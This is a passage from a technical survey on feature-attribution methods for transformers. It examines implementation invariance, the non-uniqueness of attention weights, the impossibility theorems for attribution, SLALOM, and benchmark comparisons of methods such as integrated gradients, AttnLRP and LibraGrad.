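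The two networks differ internally only when x₁ is below 1, and then both output zero. At (3, 1) both output 1. With a zero baseline, DeepLIFT gives the inputs 1.5 and −0.5 in f, but 2 and −1 in g. LRP gives the same scores as DeepLIFT if it leaves out the bias when dividing relevance proportionally. If the bias is assigned a share, LRP gives 3 and −1 in both networks, because the ε-rule on a ReLU network is then the same as Gradient × Input. LRP's violation here therefore comes from how it treats the bias. The three-factor product has no bias, so the violation there comes from the rule for products.

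### Linear attention and the softmax

The same regrouping is possible in linear attention, a variant without the softmax. Its output is the matrix product QKᵀV, where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all tokens. Software can compute this as (QKᵀ)V, which requires a table with a row and a column for every token, or as Q(KᵀV), which requires a table whose size depends only on the number of dimensions. The second order takes less computation for long inputs, so an engineer might switch to it just for speed.

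Switching the order would change AttnLRP's scores. In the first order, the values get half the relevance, and the queries and keys get a quarter each. In the second, the queries get half, and the keys and values get a quarter each.

You et al. tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They shrank the images to 14 × 14 pixels, treated each of the 196 pixels as a token, and built two networks with the same weights but different multiplication orders. Both classified 85% of the digits correctly. AttnLRP's pixel scores for the two versions had a correlation of 0.79, compared with 1.0 for integrated gradients and leave-one-out. Although 0.79 is fairly high, any difference between the scores comes from the order of multiplication.

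The same direct test is impossible in a standard transformer because the softmax comes between the two multiplications. The model must apply the softmax to all of a position's attention scores before multiplying by the values, so multiplying the keys by the values first would compute a different function. You et al. therefore conclude only that standard attention may also violate the axiom.

In fact it does, because other equivalent computations are still possible with a softmax. Suppose a head with a fixed query of 1 reads a token whose key and value are both x, and another token whose key and value are both zero. The first token's weight is 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), so the head outputs

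x / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

This is exactly SiLU, the activation function in Llama's feed-forward blocks, so a single neuron can compute the same function. At x = 1, both output 0.73, but some methods score the token differently:

| Method | Computed by a neuron | Computed by a head |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Ali and colleagues | 0.93 | 0.73 |
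| LibraGrad | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| AttnLRP | 0.73 | 0.41 |

Ali and colleagues treat the attention weight as a constant, but not the neuron's gate. AttnLRP passes all the relevance through the neuron to its input, but in the attention head it assigns half the relevance to the attention weight, and the softmax rule then loses most of that half.

LibraGrad passes this test because it freezes both the gate and the attention weight, but it fails on the three-factor product. A feed-forward block with two branches can compute xy exactly, as SiLU(x)y − SiLU(−x)y. Ignoring normalisation, two such blocks in a row can compute x₁x₂x₃ in either order. LibraGrad's halving then gives the three inputs scores of 6, 6 and 12 if the network multiplies x₁ and x₂ first, or 12, 6 and 6 if it multiplies x₂ and x₃ first.

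### Different attention weights, same output

Attention weights raise a related question, which is whether a head's output determines its weights. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved that for long enough inputs it does not. A head's output at one position is

a₁t₁ + a₂t₂ + … + aₙtₙ

where tᵢ is token i's value after the head's output matrix. If the values have d dimensions, at most d of these vectors can be linearly independent. With more than d tokens, some set of changes to the weights therefore cancels out in the sum and leaves the output the same. Softmax weights must also sum to 1, which adds one more equation, so the proof then needs more than d + 1 tokens. The weights must stay positive too, but softmax weights are never exactly zero, so there is always room for a small change.

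BERT's value vectors have 64 dimensions, so the result applies to texts of 66 tokens or more. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the attention weights can change in at least 935 independent directions without affecting the output.

When the values are plain numbers, three tokens are enough. Let the values be 4, 2 and 3:

0.7 × 4 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 3.5
0.6 × 4 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 = 3.5

The third token gets the least attention in the first case and the second most in the other.

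This alone does not violate implementation invariance, which applies only to networks that agree on every input. The two heads give the same output on this text, but they output 3.56 and 3.71 when the third token is masked. The third token's leave-one-out scores are therefore −0.06 and −0.21. Leave-one-out satisfies the axiom, but these scores differ because the heads compute different functions.

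Adding an idle head whose output matrix is zero gives a clearer violation. The model still computes the same function, but the average attention, which rollout uses, changes. If the working head's weights are 0.75 and 0.25 and the idle head's are 0.25 and 0.75, the averages are 0.5 and 0.5.

Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, object that a head might be unable to produce the alternative weights. Attention scores are products of queries and keys, so the rank of their matrix cannot exceed the number of key dimensions. Bhardwaj and colleagues constructed 1,000 random alternative sets of weights for each of a set of film reviews of 66 to 128 tokens, and all of them required a rank above the head's limit of 64. Because the alternatives were random, the test doesn't show that no achievable alternative exists,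 and they still consider the weights prone to being non-unique. They propose giving the values as many dimensions as the embeddings, 512 in their model. This made the weights unique for texts of up to about 380 tokens, with little or no loss of accuracy when the keys were small.

Norm-based scores, which Kobayashi and colleagues compute as the length of each weighted vector, solve only a small part of this problem. In the three-token example, they are 2.8, 0.4 and 0.3 under the first set of weights, and 2.4, 0.2 and 0.9 under the second. A token's norm-based score stays the same only if its weight does or if its vector has length zero. So all the scores stay fixed only when attention moves between tokens with zero vectors. Attention sinks have vectors close to zero, so moving attention from one sink to another hardly changes the norm-based scores.

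### Making the weights unique

Brunner and colleagues suggest removing the part of the weights that cannot affect the output, and call the remainder "effective attention". In the three-token example, both sets of weights become 0.48, 0.24 and 0.36. In BERT, this removed the large peak in attention to the separator token in the middle layers. Sun and Marasović also found that effective attention is less tied to the separator than raw attention in several language tasks, and recommend it for studying transformers (*Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, 2021).

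Effective attention weights need not sum to 1 and can be negative. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (Naim and Asher, 2024) uses a different projection, which keeps the sum at 1, and calls the result "efficient attention". Both sets of weights in the example become 0.58, 0.08 and 0.33. Efficient attention weights can still be negative. For example, the projection turns original weights of 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01 into 0.74, −0.07 and 0.33, so the paper's proof that the weights are never negative is wrong.

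The third token's new weight is ⅓ whether it originally received 1%, 10% or 30% of the attention. The new weights are unique because they depend only on the head's output and the values. For the same reason, they cannot show where the head attended.

### The same function of what?

A transformer computes both a function of its input text and a function of its input embeddings. Two networks can produce the same output for every text but different outputs at points in embedding space that correspond to no text.

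Integrated gradients satisfy implementation invariance for functions of embeddings but not for functions of text. In the two-token head, subtracting ln 3 from both raw attention scores changed the contribution scores but not the output. A developer could make this change for every token in the vocabulary by shifting one column of the embedding table, and the model's output would be the same for any text. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in a method that explains models of genetic variants, and says that embedding-space methods in general share it.

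One defence is that the axiom compares models under a single shared explanation setup, as *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) puts it. A zero vector means something different after the shift, so the setups differ. A mask-token baseline would solve this problem because its embedding would shift with the others.

It would not solve the problem for networks whose outputs differ at points between the embeddings. Suppose the only possible embeddings are 0 and 1. Then x₁x₂ and x₁x₂² are equal on every text. At (1, 1), with a zero baseline, integrated gradients give ½ and ½ for the first function but ⅓ and ⅔ for the second. If leave-one-out and the Shapley value replace tokens only with other tokens, they use only the model's outputs on texts, so they give both functions the same scores.

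### Behaviour and mechanism

Sundararajan and colleagues defend the axiom partly by arguing that training can arrive at either of two equivalent sets of parameters by chance, and that scores should not depend on which one results. This is convincing when the scores describe input-output behaviour. Someone who wants to know which words led a classifier to reject an application has no reason to care about the order of its matrix multiplications.

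The argument fails when we ask how information flows inside one particular network. Suppose a head gives every token the value 4 regardless of the text, so it always outputs 4. For an input of two tokens, the attention weights are 0.75 and 0.25 in one network and 0.5 and 0.5 in another. The networks compute the same function. But if we set the first token's value to zero and keep the attention weights fixed, the output falls by 3 in the first network and by 2 in the second. Scores that predict these effects must be 3 and 1 for the first network and 2 and 2 for the second, so implementation invariance rules out the correct scores. Developers ask such questions when they remove attention heads or edit a model's weights.

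Philosophers have long discussed a similar issue called multiple realisation, where different mechanisms carry out the same function. *From the Transformer to a Formal Semantics of Coordinated Transformations* (2026) cites McGrath and Russin for the view that differences in implementation can still matter to an explanation.

*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) takes an intermediate position. It argues that explanations of a model's internals should rest on what stays the same across training runs, and reports that functionally equivalent models can converge on compact shared mechanisms. This approach would separate the mechanism from features peculiar to a single run, but it is less useful for debugging, since the fault may be one of those features.

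### Canonisation

Canonisation makes relevance propagation more consistent, though not fully. Before computing scores, the software rewrites the network into a standard form that computes the same function.

The usual example is batch normalisation in image networks. After training, this layer multiplies each number by a fixed constant and adds another, so software can merge it with a neighbouring linear layer. *Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) did this for relevance propagation. Merging can change the scores a great deal. Suppose two positive inputs contribute 3 and −2 to a linear layer, and normalisation then multiplies their sum by −1. If the γ-rule doubles positive weights, the inputs score −1.5 and 0.5 when the layers are separate. After merging, the contributions are −3 and 2, so the rule doubles the second instead, and the scores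 are 3 and −4. Both pairs of scores sum to the output of −1.

Canonisation, which puts networks into a standard form, makes their explanations consistent but doesn't necessarily make them better. Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, measured its effect on several image networks. With one common set of LRP rules, canonisation raised a perturbation-based faithfulness score from 0.26 to 0.33 on DenseNet-121 and made no difference on ResNet-18. With another set, it lowered the score on EfficientNet-B0 from 0.29 to 0.20.

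Transformers are harder to canonise. LayerNorm computes its standard deviation separately for each input, so only its learned scale and shift can be merged into the next linear layer. Pahde et al. left image transformers to future work. You et al. suggest treating larger attention blocks as single units, but have not tested this.

For products, the standard form could be a single multiplication with any number of factors, each getting an equal share. Each factor in the three-factor example would then get 8, as it does under integrated gradients, and the queries, keys and values in linear attention would get a third each. A softmax head would need a rule for the head as a whole, perhaps integrated gradients applied to that head alone. Even then, the SiLU function could get different scores in a head and in a neuron, unless the rewriting also put both versions in the same standard form.

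The choice of standard form can also be arbitrary. For Sundararajan and colleagues' two ReLU networks, DeepLIFT would give scores of 1.5 and −0.5 if we rewrote both networks as f, and 2 and −1 if we rewrote both as g. Either choice would satisfy the axiom for this pair, so the axiom gives no reason to prefer either.

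## Does satisfying the axioms guarantee a faithful explanation?

Satisfying the axioms does not guarantee a faithful explanation, as a function of one variable shows. Let f rise linearly from 0 at x = 0 to 2 at x = 2, then fall linearly to 1 at x = 3 and keep falling. For an input of 3 and a baseline of 0, completeness assigns the whole change in output to the only input, so its score is 1 − 0 = 1. The score is positive even though raising the input from 3 lowers the output.

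The score correctly compares the output at 3 with the output at 0, but many people misread it as a description of what happens near 3. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) mentions a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival.

### No better than guessing

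Bilodeau and colleagues generalized this kind of example in a theorem. They consider a user who wants to know how a model responds to a small change in one input feature. For instance, a loan applicant may ask whether a higher credit score would raise or lower the predicted risk of default. The user sees only the contribution scores and must decide between two possible behaviours, such as "rising" and "falling".

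This is a hypothesis test. "Rising" is the null hypothesis, and the user has some rule that turns the scores into a probability of rejecting it. Two numbers measure how good the rule is:

- Specificity is the probability of keeping the null hypothesis when it is true.
- Sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the alternative is true. This is the statistician's term and has nothing to do with the sensitivity axiom.

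Both are worst cases, so each is the lowest probability over all models with the behaviour in question. A coin flip has a specificity and a sensitivity of 0.5. A user who ignores the scores and rejects 80% of the time has a specificity of 0.2 and a sensitivity of 0.8. Guessing always gives a total of 1, and the theorem shows that no rule based on a complete and linear method can do better:

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

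The theorem assumes that some of the baseline lies outside the small range the user is asking about. It also assumes that the class of models is flexible enough to combine the behaviours in question with straight-line pieces outside that range, which ReLU networks of moderate size can do. The linearity axiom here is the weak version that covers only additive models.

The proof relies on the gap between the input and the baseline. The function g(x) = x/3 also has a score of 1 at x = 3, but it is rising there, so a score of 1 fits both behaviours. The same behaviour near the input can also have different scores. If we keep f unchanged from x = 2 onwards but let it start at 6 when x = 0, it behaves the same near 3, but its score becomes 1 − 6 = −5. In this way, any behaviour near the input can occur with any score.

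Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to many features by using models whose output depends on only one of them. Completeness and linearity then give every other feature a score of zero. Two models with opposite behaviour can therefore have identical scores, and the user must reject the null hypothesis with the same probability p for both. Specificity is then at most 1 − p and sensitivity at most p.

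### Is completeness to blame?

The main problem is the distant baseline, although Bilodeau and colleagues partly blame completeness, because a meaningful total need not help with questions about small changes. Their proof applies completeness only to functions of a single feature, where it just means that the score is the change from the baseline. Leave-one-out scores also have this property if leaving a feature out means replacing it with its baseline value, so the theorem covers them too, even though they usually don't add up to the total.

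The plain gradient needs no baseline, and for f at x = 3 it is −1, which has the right sign. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients reliably detect whether a small enough change in a feature affects the output, but how small the change must be depends on the model. No single size works for every differentiable function, because a function can be flat within a millionth of a unit of the input and steep just beyond.

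*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation as informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other inputs that the model's output alone leaves possible. Gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, but they become informative if the model's gradient can't be too large or change too fast.

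SHAP values have the same limitation for decision trees, which predict through a series of yes-or-no tests. The values are uninformative if the trees can be arbitrarily deep, and informative if their depth is limited. The negative result holds even for additive models built from deep trees, where each SHAP value is exactly the feature's own term minus that term's average, so a correct score for one input can reveal nothing about any other input.

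All these results concern the worst case, but failures can also be common. Bilodeau and colleagues showed this for a simple class of models, ax² − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They compared the signs of the score and the slope at x = 1, using a baseline with mean zero and variance between ½ and 1. The score is positive only if a is above a threshold greater than 2, while the slope is positive whenever a is above ½. The signs therefore disagree for every a between ½ and 2, which covers about 29% of the models.

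### From continuous features to tokens

Integrated gradients trewats each token as a list of continuous numbers, called an embedding, so the theorem's argument applies directly. But the theorem is then about the effect of slightly changing an embedding. The changed embedding usually corresponds to no text, and few users of a language model would ask about such a change.

A whole token can't be increased slightly, so the natural question is what would happen if another token replaced it. Bilodeau and colleagues say that their results extend to discrete inputs with more than a few possible values, and a simple case supports this. Suppose a model outputs 1 for the one-word review "good" and 0 for a mask. The score of "good" is 1 whether the model outputs 2 or −2 for "great", so we can't tell from the score whether replacing "good" with "great" would raise or lower the output.

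If the user only wants to know what happens when a mask replaces "good", the score is exactly right. With several tokens, the problem returns because the tokens interact. The Shapley value gives two words ½ each whether either word alone is enough or both are needed, so it can't show what masking one of them would do.

The results of Günther and colleagues carry over less well. They studied tabular data with continuous features, and their proofs rely on altering a function between sampled points. A leave-one-out score, combined with the original output, gives the model's exact output on the shortened text, so that output can't be altered in the same way. If the shortened text could actually occur, the score is informative by their definition.

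The theorem limits what scores can guarantee across a whole class of models, but it doesn't show that the scores for any particular trained model are misleading. Training might rarely produce the functions used in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments give little support to this idea, since SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all of their tests on small trained networks.

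Someone with access to a model can also run it to answer questions about its behavior. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model enough times to find out. Suppose the question is whether changing a feature by up to 0.05 can ever change the output by 0.01, and suppose the output never changes faster than the feature does. A bump of height 0.01 in the output must be at least 0.02 wide, unless the edge of the range cuts it off. A random test point has a 40% chance of landing on it, so five runs find it with a probability of 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%.

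The number of runs needed rises steeply with the number of features that change together. For ten features, the chance of detection per run drops to 0.4¹⁰, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs.

Running the model once more with one token replaced shows exactly how that replacement changes the output. But the output can change by any amount from one word to another, so the result for "great" doesn't guarantee anything about the result for "fine". Checking every possible replacement at one position takes one run per token in the vocabulary.

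### Repeated tokens and SLALOM

Another objection applies to any method that gives each token a single score. People tend to add these scores, so they take scores of 3 and 0.5 to mean that removing both tokens would lower the output by 3.5. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) argue in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* that adding scores this way describes softmax attention poorly.

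Leemann and colleagues consider a text that repeats one token. If the token's value is 4, an attention head outputs 4 for one copy, 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 4 = 4 for two copies, and 4 again for ten. An additive model that gives the token a weight of 4 would output 4, 8 and 40. Adding layers to the transformer doesn't change its result, because identical tokens produce identical vectors at every position. They conclude that a transformer can't match an additive model on texts of every length unless the output is constant or depends only on the first token.

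The proof leaves out positional encodings and requires texts that consist entirely of one repeated token. BERT and many other models add a special token at the start, so their inputs don't meet this requirement, and a model can use the start token to recover the sum of the ordinary tokens' weights. Suppose a head attends equally to the start token and to n ordinary tokens. It can output two numbers: the sum of the ordinary tokens' weights divided by n + 1, and 1/(n + 1), which comes from the start token. Dividing the first by the second gives the sum. A large enough feed-forward block can approximate this division for texts of limited length.

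The argument also fails if a mask token replaces each removed token, because the input length then stays the same, and an average over a fixed number of tokens is a sum divided by a constant. Leemann and colleagues therefore overstate their case when they call transformers "structurally incapable" of representing additive models.

Leemann and colleagues tested whether trained models learn to add word weights. They made artificial texts from ten words, each with a fixed weight, and generated the labels from the sum of the weights. They trained BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 on these texts, then tested them on repetitions of the word "perfect". The transformers' outputs barely changed with the number of repetitions, while simple fully connected networks learned the sum fairly well. Texts containing only "perfect" would have been very rare in training, so poor extrapolation may explain part of the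 failure.

Their alternative, SLALOM, gives each token two scores. The value v is the output the token would produce alone, and the importance s determines its weight among other tokens:

output = a₁v₁ + … + aₙvₙ, with aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

This is the same formula as for a single attention head, so SLALOM describes the two-token head exactly. The values are 4 and 2, and the importances are ln 3 and 0. Three runs of the model are enough to find them. Running each token alone gives its value. Running both together gives 3.5, which is three quarters of the way from 2 to 4, so the weights must be 0.75 and 0.25. These scores correctly predict that the output becomes 2 without the first token and 4 without the second.

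A real language model has more than one attention head, so SLALOM can only approximate it. When Leemann and colleagues removed up to ten random tokens from a text, SLALOM predicted the new output with up to 70% less error than the next best method. But SLALOM ignores word order, so it can't distinguish "not bad, good" from "not good, bad". It also can't describe a classifier that outputs 1 only when "New", "York" and "Times" are all present. Each word alone produces 0, so SLALOM gives each word a value of 0, and any average of those values is also 0.

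Leemann and colleagues also combine the two scores into one, v × exp(s), for users who want a simple ranking. In the head, this gives 12 and 2, the same ratio as the simple split of 3 and 0.5. They present this score as proportional to the rate at which the output changes when a token gradually fades out. The correct rate is a × (v − output), which is 0.375 for the first token and −0.375 for the second. Their score is positive for both tokens, so it doesn't show that the second token lowers the output.

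### Products of many inputs

The "New York Times" classifier multiplies three inputs that are each 1 or 0. Removing any of the words lowers the output by 1, whether one, two or all three are missing. There are seven possible removals, and no set of three scores predicts them all:

| Score of each word | Error with one word removed | Error with two removed | Error with all removed | Total over all seven |
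|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⅓ (Shapley value) | ⅔ | ⅓ | 0 | 3 |
| ½ | ½ | 0 | ½ | 2 |
| 1 (leave-one-out) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

The lowest possible total is 2, and the scores that achieve it don't satisfy completeness, because they add up to 1.5.

*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) proves lower bounds on this total error for products of any number of inputs, and on the corresponding error for adding inputs to a sum of two overlapping products. The paper calls the inputs "correlated", meaning that the function multiplies them together. It calculates the bounds for up to 20 inputs and conjectures that the error grows exponentially.

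For a single product, the minimum total error is one less than the largest binomial coefficient for that number of inputs. Some set of equal scores achieves this minimum because the inputs are interchangeable. The minimum is 2 for three inputs and 184,755 for 20, so it grows almost exponentially.

The number of possible removals grows even faster, however. With 20 inputs there are 1,048,575, so the average error is only 0.18, compared with 0.29 for three inputs. The result is therefore less alarming than the totals suggest, but some individual errors are still large. The best scores for 20 inputs are about 0.1 each, so they predict that removing a single input lowers the output by 0.1, when it actually lowers it by 1.

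Giving scores to groups of inputs solves the problem. If "New York Times" gets a single score of 1, and removing any word counts as removing the group, all seven predictions are correct. *Sum-of-Parts* proves that a polynomial with m terms never needs more than m groups. In the two-token head with masking, the pair can keep the −2.5 for having both tokens as its own score, instead of the two tokens splitting it. Masking the first token then removes its own 4 and the pair's −2.5, so the output falls by 1.5, as it should. But n tokens can form 2ⁿ − 1 groups, and listing that many scores explains very little.

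### Retrained models and correlated words

Correlation between inputs causes a different problem. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of their importance can be faithful, stable and complete. A stable ranking is the same for every model that training might produce. "Complete" here means that the ranking decides every pair of features, not that scores add up to a total.

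The proof is short. Suppose "wonderful" and "superb" nearly always appear in the same reviews. One training run may produce a model that relies more on "wonderful", and another may produce one that relies more on "superb". A ranking that puts either word first for both models is wrong about one of them. Caraker and colleagues suggest averaging the scores across 25 or more retrained models, which leaves such words roughly tied.

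The theorem has less to do with faithfulness than its name suggests, because it takes each model's scores as given and counts a ranking as faithful if it agrees with them. People debugging one model can still rank its tokens, since they don't need the ranking to hold for other models. But the theorem does undermine claims that go beyond one model, such as the claim that "wonderful" matters more than "superb" in film reviews generally.

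Caraker and colleagues also say that Bilodeau and colleagues proved completeness and linearity can't coexist. That is wrong, because SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both.

A similar confusion between a model and its data affects the debate about suppressor variables. These have no statistical association with the quantity a model predicts, but they help the model cancel out noise. Suppose one sensor measures a patient's temperature plus the warmth of the room, and another measures only the warmth of the room. A good model subtracts the second reading from the first, although the second alone reveals nothing about the patient. *Explainable AI needs formalization* criticises Shapley values, integrated gradients and LRP for giving such variables nonzero scores. But the model uses the second sensor, so a score of zero would be unfaithful to it. The nonzero score is misleading only if it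 is read as a claim that the second reading is related to the patient's temperature.

### Ruling scores out

A defender of the axioms can accept all of these results and still argue that the axioms rule out bad scores, even if passing them doesn't show that a score is good. For example, the rule that gives all the credit to the first token fails the null player axiom, and so do attention weights in a model that always outputs 5. Both can therefore be rejected as measures of what affects the output without running an experiment.

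This defence is sound as long as people don't use an axiom as a test of success. Sarpong and Commey describe a faithfulness measure that checks whether the scores add up to the change in output. Methods that satisfy completeness pass it automatically, and the first-token rule would get a perfect result.

Axioms can exclude good scores as well as bad ones. Completeness, for example, rules out leave-one-out scores, even though they exactly measure the effect of masking one token. Violating an axiom is therefore a reason to reject a score only if the axiom suits the question the score is meant to answer.

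Experiments don't settle the matter neutrally. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that the comprehensiveness and sufficiency tests and a measure of how well scores predict changes in the output can rank the same two explanations differently. Such disagreement arises easily, even when the only test is how well scores predict the effect of removing words. In the "New York Times" example, scores of 1 predict best when one word is removed, scores of ½ when two are removed, and scores of ⅓ when all three are removed.

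### Faithful to which intervention?

Madsen and colleagues avoid this problem by defining faithfulness relative to a stated family of interventions, such as masking any single token. They call their two conditions agreement and validity.

Agreement sets a tolerance ξ for the error of the scores' predictions:

|actual change in the logit − predicted change| ≤ ξ

Validity requires that training prepared the model for the altered inputs.

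This definition resolves the paradox of the function at the start of this section. If the only intervention is to replace the input with the baseline, the score of 1 is faithful with a tolerance of zero. If the interventions include raising the input from 3 to 3.5, the positive score has the wrong sign for that change, because the output falls by 0.5. Under this definition, the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues means that faithfulness for one family of interventions does not guarantee faithfulness for another.

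The definition also makes it possible to calculate how much a single number per token can achieve. For the two-token head, suppose that we predict the effect of masking both tokens by adding their scores. The largest error of each set of scores is then:

| Scores | Masking either token | Masking either token or both |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out: 1.5 and −0.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Simple split: 3 and 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
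| Shapley value with masking: 2.75 and 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Lowest error for the wider family: 2.33 and 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Leave-one-out has no error on the narrower family, by construction, but it is the worst of the four on the wider one. No pair of scores has a maximum error below 0.83 on the wider family, so a user who needs more accuracy needs a richer explanation, such as SLALOM's two scores per token or a separate score for the pair of tokens. The scores with the lowest maximum error add up to 2.67 rather than 3.5, so even here the most accurate scores don't satisfy completeness.

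Validity is harder to check than agreement, because it depends on how developers trained the model. Steerling-8B meets the condition for masks, but most text generators don't. For them, swapping one plausible word for another probably comes closer to validity, because the result is still ordinary text. Steerling-8B learned to respond to masks during training, but that doesn't guarantee a sensible response to every combination of masked tokens.

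Madsen and colleagues define a token's contribution as its leave-one-out score, with a mask in place of the token, but they compute it with integrated gradients. The two scores can differ when tokens interact, so training the model on masked inputs doesn't by itself make the computed scores faithful to the effect of masking.

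## Do methods that satisfy more axioms score better in tests?

Methods that satisfy more axioms don't consistently score better in tests. Integrated gradients satisfy more axioms than most methods but finish near the bottom in several published comparisons, and some of the best results come from methods whose scores don't add up to the output. However, changing a method so that its scores do add up usually improves its results. These findings are compatible because the change also affects how the method ranks the tokens, and most tests measure only the ranking.

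### Correlation with leave-one-out scores

You et al. compared four methods on BERT classifiers for two sets of film reviews, SST (single sentences) and IMDB (full-length reviews). They masked one token at a time, recorded the change in the predicted class's logit, and correlated these leave-one-out scores with each method's scores.

They also ran perturbation tests that remove either the lowest-scored or the highest-scored tokens first. Better scores produce a larger gap between the two results.

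| Method | Correlation, SST | Correlation, IMDB | Gap, SST | Gap, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| Rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| Ali and colleagues | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 3.14 |

Integrated gradients come last in every column, even behind rollout, which does not depend on the output being explained. Integrated gradients had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out in the linear attention networks that You and colleagues trained on handwritten digits. AttnLRP's correlation was 0.07 or −0.07, depending on the order of multiplication.

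You and colleagues conclude that implementation invariance is necessary but not sufficient for agreement with leave-one-out. Their results support the claim that it is not sufficient, but not the claim that it is necessary, because the rules of Ali and colleagues agree best with leave-one-out even though they also violate it.

The correlation of −0.37 is surprising. Without biases, linear attention is a sum of products of three inputs. Within any one product, the integrated gradients and leave-one-out scores for each input have the same sign, so one would expect a positive correlation.

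The way You et al. normalised the scores may be partly responsible. They divided each set of scores by its total before computing the correlation, which reverses every sign if the total is negative. Scores of 1 and −2, for example, become −1 and 2. The total for integrated gradients is negative whenever the baseline has a higher logit than the input. If a classifier rates the baseline as strongly positive, this could happen for many positive reviews, and their reversed correlations would cancel the others in the average. The averages alone can't show how often this happened.

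To find out why AttnLRP does worse than the rules of Ali and colleagues, You and colleagues replaced it with those rules a few layers at a time. The main difference is that Ali and colleagues freeze the attention weights. On SST, freezing attention in the last six of BERT's twelve layers raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.55, slightly more than freezing it everywhere. Freezing only the first six raised it to 0.29. On IMDB, no combination exceeded 0.30, and freezing only the last two layers lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20.

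Freezing attention also restores conservation, but the SST result doesn't test that axiom. The result is a correlation, which stays the same if we add a constant to every score or multiply them all by a positive number, so the total can be wrong without affecting it.

Flat attention is a better explanation. Suppose a head attends equally to three tokens with values 4, 3 and 2, so its output is 3. Freezing attention gives scores of 1.33, 1 and 0.67, while leave-one-out gives 0.5, 0 and −0.5. The two sets correlate perfectly, even though the third token's score is positive in the first and negative in the second. You et al. observed fairly flat attention in several of BERT's middle and later layers, where freezing helped most on SST.

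### Same axioms, different results

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht compared 14 methods on BERT classifiers. They masked the highest-scored 10% of tokens, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, and averaged the fall in the predicted class's probability. Three of the methods were versions of attention flow that differ only in their capacities:

| Capacities | Result on IMDB |
|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.313 |
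| Gradients of the attention weights | 0.491 |
| Weights multiplied by gradients | 0.498 |

The first of these was the worst of all 14 methods and the last was the best.

All three versions appear to satisfy the same axioms. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht define them as different inputs to a single optimisation problem with the log-barrier penalty, and their proof that the flows are Shapley values doesn't depend on the capacities. They don't specifically say that the benchmark used the penalty for plain attention flow, but it probably did, since each version took 2.30 or 2.31 seconds to run on the same sentence.

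If so, the Shapley axioms cannot explain the difference between 0.313 and 0.498. The better versions use gradients of the explained output, while plain attention flow ignores that output. In all three versions, the flows add up to a total flow rather than to the model's output. Integrated gradients (0.350) and KernelSHAP (0.367), which estimates Shapley values from sampled subsets, do aim to divide up the output, but both did worse than the gradient versions.

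Weighting by gradients helped less on other datasets. It raised the result from 0.371 to 0.427 on SST and from 0.398 to 0.429 on Yelp reviews, where an early form of relevance propagation did best with 0.443.

Some of the published figures also look like copying errors. In a second test, which masks the lowest-scored tokens, plain attention flow has the same two results for Amazon reviews as in the first test. In a table of classification measures, raw attention and plain gradients have the same value in 19 of 20 places. The IMDB results above show no such problem, but the benchmark needs to be repeated independently.

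### Before and after a repair

Comparing a method with a repaired version of itself tests an axiom better because fewer other things change. Mehri and colleagues did this for eight gradient-based methods on image classifiers. They hid patches of each image, starting with the highest-scored, and measured how quickly the model lost its original prediction. A higher result means the model lost it faster.

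The LibraGrad repair raised Gradient × Input's average test result over seven image models from 30.7 to 45.1, compared with 25.4 for random scores. All the other methods also improved on average, though GenAtt, a hybrid of attention and gradients, gained only 2.8 points.

Mehri and colleagues call the improvement universal, but their tables contain exceptions. On medical X-rays, for example, the repair lowered the result for Gradient × Input from 25.5 to 21.6.

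They also tested FullGrad+ on an image model called EVA2-S, leaving out one part of the repair at a time. FullGrad+ adds up Gradient × Input scores from every layer and includes scores for the biases.

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| No repair | 48.0 |
| Full repair | 71.7 |
| Without the repair to LayerNorm | 49.9 |
| Without the repair to attention | 65.2 |
| Without either of these two | 61.2 |
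| Without halving the feed-forward branches | 67.0 |
| Without the repair to the activation function | 71.6 |
| Without scores for the biases | 71.5 |

The benefit seems to come from removing particular distortions in the gradient, especially the one from LayerNorm, rather than from making the total exact. Leaving out the activation repair or the bias scores breaks the exact total but lowers the result by at most 0.2 points. When LayerNorm is unrepaired, repairing attention lowers the result from 61.2 to 49.9.

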